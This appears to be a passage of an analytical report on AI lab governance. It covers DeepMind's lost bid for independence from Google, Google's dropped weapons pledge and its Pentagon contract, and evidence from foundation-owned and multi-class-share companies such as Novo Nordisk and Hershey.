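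After Google called off the talks, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the effort was over. He said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Two years earlier, the public had read about a board with the power to keep Google from controlling AGI. The new reviewers had a conflict of interest because they depended on Google for their pay and careers.

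Google had ordinary commercial reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind, paid for its losses and badly wanted to earn money from its research, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. An independent DeepMind might also have become a competitor. Few boards would give up such a company for nothing, and the founders had no votes to force Google to agree.

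Matters probably got worse when Sundar Pichai took over as Google's chief executive. Knowles contrasts Pichai's more commercial approach with the free rein Hassabis had after the sale. That freedom seems to have depended on who ran Google. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Pichai declared a "code red" and told DeepMind to build a large language model, which became Gemini.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind (2023) announced the merger as a way to speed up progress and develop AI safely. Hassabis ran the combined unit, but he had considered leaving Google before the merger, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. The merger gave him more researchers and more influence over Google's products, but it left DeepMind less separate from Google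 than ever.

### The end of the weapons pledge

Google's best-known promise about military AI came from a staff protest in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and several resigned. Google abandoned the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

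On 4 February 2025 Google removed both promises. It committed instead to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The new wording lets Google build products that the old wording ruled out, if it decides that its oversight is good enough.

Hassabis defended the revised principles in a blog post co-written with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (Fortune, 2025). Hassabis may have changed his mind, as many people did when AI became important to national defence, or he may have put his name to a decision he could not stop. An employee in his position would probably have written the same post in either case.

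In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that OpenAI, xAI and others had signed similar contracts. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon told its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

Hassabis and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had also personally pledged in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The table shows what became of the three sets of commitments.

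| Commitment | Who could undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The ethics agreement signed before the 2014 sale | Probably Google, once it owned DeepMind | By 2021 Google executives filled most of the ethics board |
| Google's AI principles of 2018 | Google, at any time | Google dropped the limits on weapons and surveillance in 2025 |
| Hassabis and Dean's pledge of 2018 | Nobody, but nobody could enforce it either | Both were still at Google when it signed the contract |

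*Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (OECD, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the Pentagon contract, which has no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. In Transformer, Turner argued that Dean's pledge required Dean to threaten to leave, and that a pledge binds "even when it is personally costly". He guessed that Dean had not done so, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least some binding limits.

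Turner's guess may be wrong, since Google could have heard a threat and signed anyway. The contract also doesn't prove that anyone is using Gemini in an autonomous weapon. But it permits any lawful use, so two men who had promised not to support such weapons were helping to run a company that had given up the right to refuse that use if it was lawful.

### Bargaining without votes

After DeepMind's founders sold their shares, they could bargain only by threatening to take their skills elsewhere. That threat works if Google believes it. As an invented example, suppose a military contract is worth $500 million to Google and losing a famous scientist would cost it $2 billion. Google should then give up the contract only if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the scientist will leave over it.

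Google knew that Hassabis had good reasons to stay. If he had left, he would have lost his computing power and most of his colleagues, and Google would have kept the models they had built. Every year he complained and stayed made his next threat to leave a little less believable. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had offered them all jobs.

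After the Pentagon deal, which more than 600 Google employees opposed in a letter, DeepMind staff in London asked Google in May 2026 to recognise two unions that would represent about 1,000 people. They wanted the old weapons pledge back and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Twelve years after the sale to Google, they also renewed the request for an ethics body that Google did not control.

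Nolan reported that 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind supported the bid, though staff in general had not voted. Current and former employees told her that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since Project Maven. One researcher said that this power had never been very direct, and had come from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough".

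Yet Google's best researchers had plenty of other offers in 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic with two other veterans of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure prediction program. Staff told Fortune (2026) that people had recently left partly because of low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed. When people leave one by one for different reasons, Google worries about pay and morale, but it is not forced to change who reviews its military contracts.

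On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" as AGI approached. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

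### What Google's money bought

The case for the sale is that DeepMind did its best work with Google's money. Its AlphaGo program beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and Hassabis and Jumper won their Nobel prize for AlphaFold, which followed in 2020. Neither program had to make money quickly. CSET doubted that such advances would have been possible without a rich parent company, and Hassabis said at Davos in 2026 that he felt no "immediate pressure" to make hasty decisions about earning money.

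Independent laboratories have had to find that money elsewhere. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, so Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered less than four weeks of its losses. To attract investors, OpenAI gave up its profit caps and came close to giving up nonprofit control. An independent DeepMind might have faced the same choice, and its nonprofit board might have looked strong only until the company needed another $10 billion. Google can also bring DeepMind's work to billions of people, which matters if the mission is to spread the benefits of AI.

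This argument is strongest for the years before ChatGPT, when Google could still wait. Since then, Google, which had protected DeepMind from investors, has put it under commercial pressure itself. The argument is also much stronger for science than for control, because money helped DeepMind predict the shapes of proteins but did not give anyone outside Google the power to stop a dangerous release or a military contract.

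Independence might not have put safety first, either. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with "winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. If that is right, he might have developed AI just as fast at an independent laboratory. He had already been paid for his shares and could not have sold shares in a nonprofit. His long campaign for a nonprofit structure is therefore still evidence that he wanted more than money, though it is weaker evidence that he wanted other people to be able to overrule him.

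Dean left Google on the day Hassabis stepped back, and got some of what DeepMind's founders had wanted. His new company, Discovery Loop, is an independent public benefit corporation, and Google will invest in it and supply its computing power. He told the *New York Times* that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google could easily agree to this because it was not giving up a laboratory it owned. DeepMind's founders were also free to set terms before the January 2014 sale, and they obtained a promise from Google.

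## Older companies under foundation or founder control

The structures at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new for anyone to know how they will work over decades. Nonprofits have controlled some European and American manufacturers for about a century, and many founders have kept control of their companies through shares with extra votes. These companies have been through poor results, takeover bids and changes of leadership, so there is more evidence of what nonprofits and founders do with their control under pressure.

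### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business. An entrepreneur usually creates it to secure the company's future and irrevocably gives it the shares, as Thomsen explains in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018). Most such foundations aim both to preserve and develop the company and to spend its dividends on good causes such as research. The foundation's board typically elects its own members. It appoints the company's directors, approves mergers and new share issues, and usually wants a say in the choice of chief executive.

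The model is most common in Denmark, where foundations control the three largest companies. Thomsen estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5 per cent of Danish jobs, half of all research and development, and 70 per cent of the stock market's value. A government agency, the Foundation Authority, supervises the foundations. It can demand any information, must approve changes to a foundation's charter and can replace its board, though it rarely does. It cannot overrule business decisions.

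The US Congress almost abolished industrial foundations in 1969 because lawmakers feared that foundation managers would become absorbed in running the business and neglect their charitable work. A private foundation and people connected with it may now together hold no more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock, and a foundation that keeps more eventually owes a tax of twice the value of the excess. The OpenAI Foundation can control a business because it is not legally a private foundation.

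### Novo Nordisk's new board

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 per cent of the company's shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings, but has about 77 per cent of the votes, because most of the foundation's shares carry ten times as many votes as those the public can buy.

In August 2025, after a fall in the share price, Novo Nordisk named Mike Doustdar chief executive to revive sales of Wegovy. The foundation and the company's directors then disagreed about how much of the board to replace. According to B2B News' *Leadership shakeup hits Novo Nordisk amid foundation dispute* (2025), the chair, Helge Lund, said the directors had proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration".

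On 21 October the company announced that Lund and six other directors would leave the board. Novo Nordisk (2025) reported that on 14 November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who chaired the foundation, as the new chair. Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, was the only shareholder-elected director to keep his seat. The four directors elected by employees also stayed, Deccan Herald reported.

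The foundation needed only 24 days from the announcement to the vote. Lund's side had little reason to fight an election it was certain to lose. The foundation also had its own candidates ready, including a former head of the company. It left the new chief executive in place, so employees did not have to choose between their leader and the owner. OpenAI's directors had just as clear a legal right to act in November 2023, but they removed a popular leader without a successor the staff would accept.

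The foundation also had goals that other shareholders could support. It wanted to speed up change and restore the company's momentum, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation*. Its success is good evidence that a nonprofit can discipline a struggling business, but provides little evidence about whether one would make a thriving business give up profit to protect the public.

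The new board also brought the foundation closer to the company it supervises. Thomsen and Henry Hansmann use the term "managerial distance" for the degree to which a foundation and its company have separate boards and interests. A foundation whose chair also chairs the company's board is likely to be well informed but may be slow to admit that the company has gone wrong. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors likewise sit on the board of the company it oversees.

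### The attempt to sell Hershey

Milton Hershey, the founder of the Hershey chocolate company, left a charitable trust to support a boarding school for needy children. In 2002 the trust owned 32 per cent of the company's shares and had 77 per cent of the votes, almost the same proportions as at Novo Nordisk. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey. The trustees decided to sell their controlling stake and spread the money across other investments.

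Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, reconstruct what followed day by day. News of the plan broke on 25 July, and the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, the company's home town, feared for their jobs and began a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, asked a court to stop the trustees. His office had reportedly urged them to diversify only months before, but he was now running for governor.

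On 4 September a judge temporarily blocked the sale, citing the harm it would do to employees and the community. The trustees replied that the trust existed for the school, not the town, and that its deed gave them full power over its investments. Legal experts expected them to win on appeal.

The trustees abandoned the sale before the appeal court ruled. On 17 September they met for ten hours to consider a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, which promised to keep the local factories open. The chair of the trustees had received death threats and was living under armed guard. The trustees voted by ten to seven to reject every bid, and the next day the shares fell to $65. All seven who had wanted to continue with the sale soon left the board, along with three others. A new state law then required trustees in this position to consider how their decisions would affect the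 local economy, and to prove that a sale was necessary if the attorney general challenged it.

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost with an event study, which separates the effect of news on a share price from ordinary market movements. The announcement raised Hershey's value by more than 25 per cent, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12 per cent. They estimated that shareholders lost about $2.7 billion in total. The school's trust lost about $850 million of that, or roughly $62,000 for every Hershey employee.

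These figures are a better measure of the school's loss than of society's. A buyer might have paid a high price because it expected to close factories, in which case part of the shareholders' gain would have come from the workers. But Fisher's intervention still lost a great deal of money for the children the trust was meant to serve, and the company announced layoffs in 2007 anyway.

Novo Nordisk's foundation and Hershey's trust each held about 77 per cent of the votes in their companies. The foundation used its votes to choose directors, and no outsider had grounds to object. Hershey's trustees wanted to give up control, but charity law gave an elected official a say in that decision. The trustees also disagreed among themselves and faced pressure from local residents.

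The Hershey case may encourage people who want a nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, since an attorney general can make it hard for a charity to sell. It should also worry them, because Fisher used his power on behalf of the town, not the charity's beneficiaries. Hershey's residents were well organised and could vote for governor, while most of the people whom a dangerous AI model might harm do not vote in California or Delaware.

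### How foundation-owned companies perform

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others, allowing for differences in size, industry and profitability. The foundation-owned companies depended less on debt, with shareholders' equity making up 52 per cent of their assets, against 42 per cent elsewhere. Their managers also left less often, but this difference disappeared after a year of losses, which suggests that foundations are patient owners who still intervene when a company does badly.

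Thomsen and colleagues estimated that 30 per cent of foundation-owned companies last more than 40 years, compared with 10 per cent of others. They acknowledge that part of the gap arises because founders usually give foundations companies that are already established. This effect could be large. If a third of ordinary companies reach the age of 15, and 10 per cent reach 40, then 30 per cent of those that reach 15 also reach 40. Foundations that received only 15-year-old companies could therefore match the study's figure without improving any company's chances of survival.

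The evidence on profits is mixed. According to Thomsen's review, Børsting and colleagues studied all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012. The large ones earned higher returns on their assets than other large companies, while the small ones did worse than other small companies. German foundation-owned companies had lower returns on shareholders' money than similar businesses. Kuhn and Thomsen came closest to isolating the effect of ownership. They compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar ones that did not, and found no significant difference in performance.

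Foundation-owned companies have steadier profits, and caution can help in a crisis. Norwegian savings banks that had no owners earned 0.88 per cent on their assets between 1985 and 2002, compared with 0.32 per cent at commercial banks, mainly because the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992 hurt them less.

Control by a charity does not seem to keep executives' pay down. In Denmark in 2010, managers of foundation-owned companies earned more than other managers, although they were better educated. Nguyen and Moursli (2024) offer a possible reason in *Foundation-controlled firms and CEO compensation*. A foundation gives away part of what it receives from the company, so it gains less from watching the managers closely. In their model, it relies on pay to motivate them instead.

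Thomsen concludes that foundation-owned companies perform roughly as well as others, which is better than economic theory predicts. He advocates the model, and interested parties such as the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls a brewer, help fund this research. But he also reports failures. Local politicians dominate the boards of the foundations that own many Italian banks, and those banks have more bad loans. In the Netherlands, managers have used foundations mainly to protect themselves from takeovers.

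### How common multi-class shares are, and how they perform

Founders who want lasting control more often use multi-class shares. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 companies with more than one share class among the 90 that listed in the United States in 2025 (41 per cent), up from under 7 per cent in 2000. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

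Ritter also calculated what investors earned in the three years after buying at the end of the first day's trading. The last column compares each group with older listed companies of similar size and valuation.

| Companies listed from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, several classes | 309 | 42.7% | 18.6 points better |
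| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | 2.4 points worse |
| Other industries, several classes | 615 | 22.9% | 12.1 points worse |
| Other industries, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | 13.8 points worse |

Defenders of founder control can cite the first row, but MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* reaches the opposite result. The typical company with several classes of shares trailed the American market by about 22 percentage points a year, compared with about 16 for one with a single class. MSCI used medians and Ritter used averages, which may explain much of the disagreement. If nine companies each lose 20 per cent and the tenth gains 500 per cent, the average return is 32 per cent but the median is a loss of 20 per cent. A few giants such as Google and Facebook could have raised Ritter's averages in the same way.

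Returns after a listing are also a poor test of whether the structure is good for a company. By Jensen and Meckling's argument, investors who expect a founder to misuse control pay less at the start, so they can still earn a normal return. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) describes evidence of this from the 1990s, when companies with several classes of shares sold for less relative to their earnings but did not perform unusually badly afterwards. It considers the research overall inconclusive about whether such shares raise or lower a company's value.

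### The founder's vision and the risk of abuse

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argued in 2016 that founders want control mainly to carry out a plan whose value investors cannot see. A plan that takes ten years may look like a failure after two, and investors with enough votes might stop it. If the plan works, every shareholder gains in proportion to their holding, so the founder's wish for control need not be selfish.

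Giving founders extra votes can help or hurt other shareholders, as an invented example shows. After a bad start, investors think a founder's plan is equally likely to make the company worth $200 billion or $40 billion, an average of $120 billion. A new manager would make it worth $130 billion, so they replace the founder. This loses shareholders $70 billion if the plan was good and saves them $90 billion if it was bad. Extra votes would have kept the founder in place either way, so they help shareholders only if founders who obtain them tend to be right. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Chemmanur and Jiao in which founders with strong reputations choose shares with extra votes, in industries where slow projects are worth most.

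Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel think the case for founder control weakens with time. A founder who was the best leader at 35 may not be at 65, and many founders sell shares as they age. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder can hold half the votes with only 9.1 per cent of the company. That founder bears $91 million of every $1 billion that a bad decision costs, and may accept the loss for a pet project or a relative's career. The founder is also unlikely to give up control. If ending the extra votes would make the company worth $10 billion more, the founder would gain only $910 million, and would refuse if being in charge was worth more than that to them.

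Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore favour a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a fixed number of years unless the other shareholders renew them. Anthropic's Class F share has no such time limit.

The research on company age mostly supports Bebchuk and Kastiel. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, whose work Adams and Ferreira review, matched 563 newly listed companies that had several classes of shares with similar companies that had one. At the end of the first year, investors valued the companies with several classes about 14 per cent more highly relative to their assets. This premium was limited to companies whose founder-managers were under 49, and it faded, becoming a discount from the seventh year. Kim and Michaely found a similar pattern. Share prices rose by 4.4 per cent when mature companies announced a move to a single class, but hardly changed when young companies did.

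Evidence that extra votes protect bad chief executives is weaker. Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 companies that had several classes of shares with 158 that had one. Each year, about 7 per cent of chief executives in both groups left for reasons other than a takeover, and poor performance was about as common a reason in each. But many chief executives of companies with several classes lacked control themselves. In nearly 60 per cent of American listings of such companies between 1988 and 2017, the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes. Only Musk's own votes can remove him from SpaceX, so these averages are of little use in judging his case.

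Masulis, Wang and Xie found that companies with a wider gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake paid their chief executives more and made worse acquisitions. They did not prove that the gap was the cause.

Founders who can get money elsewhere can demand more control. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder control was more common when private finance was plentiful (*The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). This probably applies to AI companies, because investors have competed for years to fund their founders.

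### Patience, capital and harm to outsiders

Other results apply less well to AI companies. Danish foundation-owned companies can be patient partly because they reinvest their own profits and avoid issuing shares that would dilute the foundation. This slows their growth, which was 4.8 per cent a year between 2000 and 2012, against 6.7 per cent for other companies. A brewer can tolerate slow growth, but an AI company that grew so slowly would soon fall behind its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic need huge sums from outsiders, so their nonprofit and trust face a pressure that Danish foundations mostly avoid.

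More encouragingly for AI companies, Kuhn and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies did better when they were large and spent heavily on research, a pattern they did not find among other companies. Thomsen suggests that long-term owners have an advantage where products take years to develop.

A safety mission also needs a different measure of success. Danish foundations generally have a duty to keep their companies in business, so survival is a fair test of them. But OpenAI's nonprofit might have to hold back or even close a profitable business to serve its mission. A high survival rate among companies controlled by nonprofits like this could mean that the nonprofits were doing their job well or that they never dared to use their power.

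Researchers on multi-class shares have mostly studied whether shareholders gain, but at an AI company the harm to outsiders could be much larger than any gain to shareholders. If founder control made a $1 trillion company worth 14 per cent more, shareholders would gain $140 billion. But if it also added one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost the public $20 trillion, the expected harm would be $200 billion. A careful founder might instead use the same freedom to lower that chance by one percentage point, for an expected public gain of $200 billion. Investors and regulators cannot learn from studies of share prices which kind of founder they have.

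Time limits on founder control also suit ordinary companies better than AI companies. A clause that ended Anthropic's Class F share seven years after its listing would take effect in late 2033. That might be soon enough to protect shareholders from an ageing founder. But if AGI arrives anywhere near as soon as Altman expects, the founders will have made their most important decisions about AI long before the clause removed their votes.
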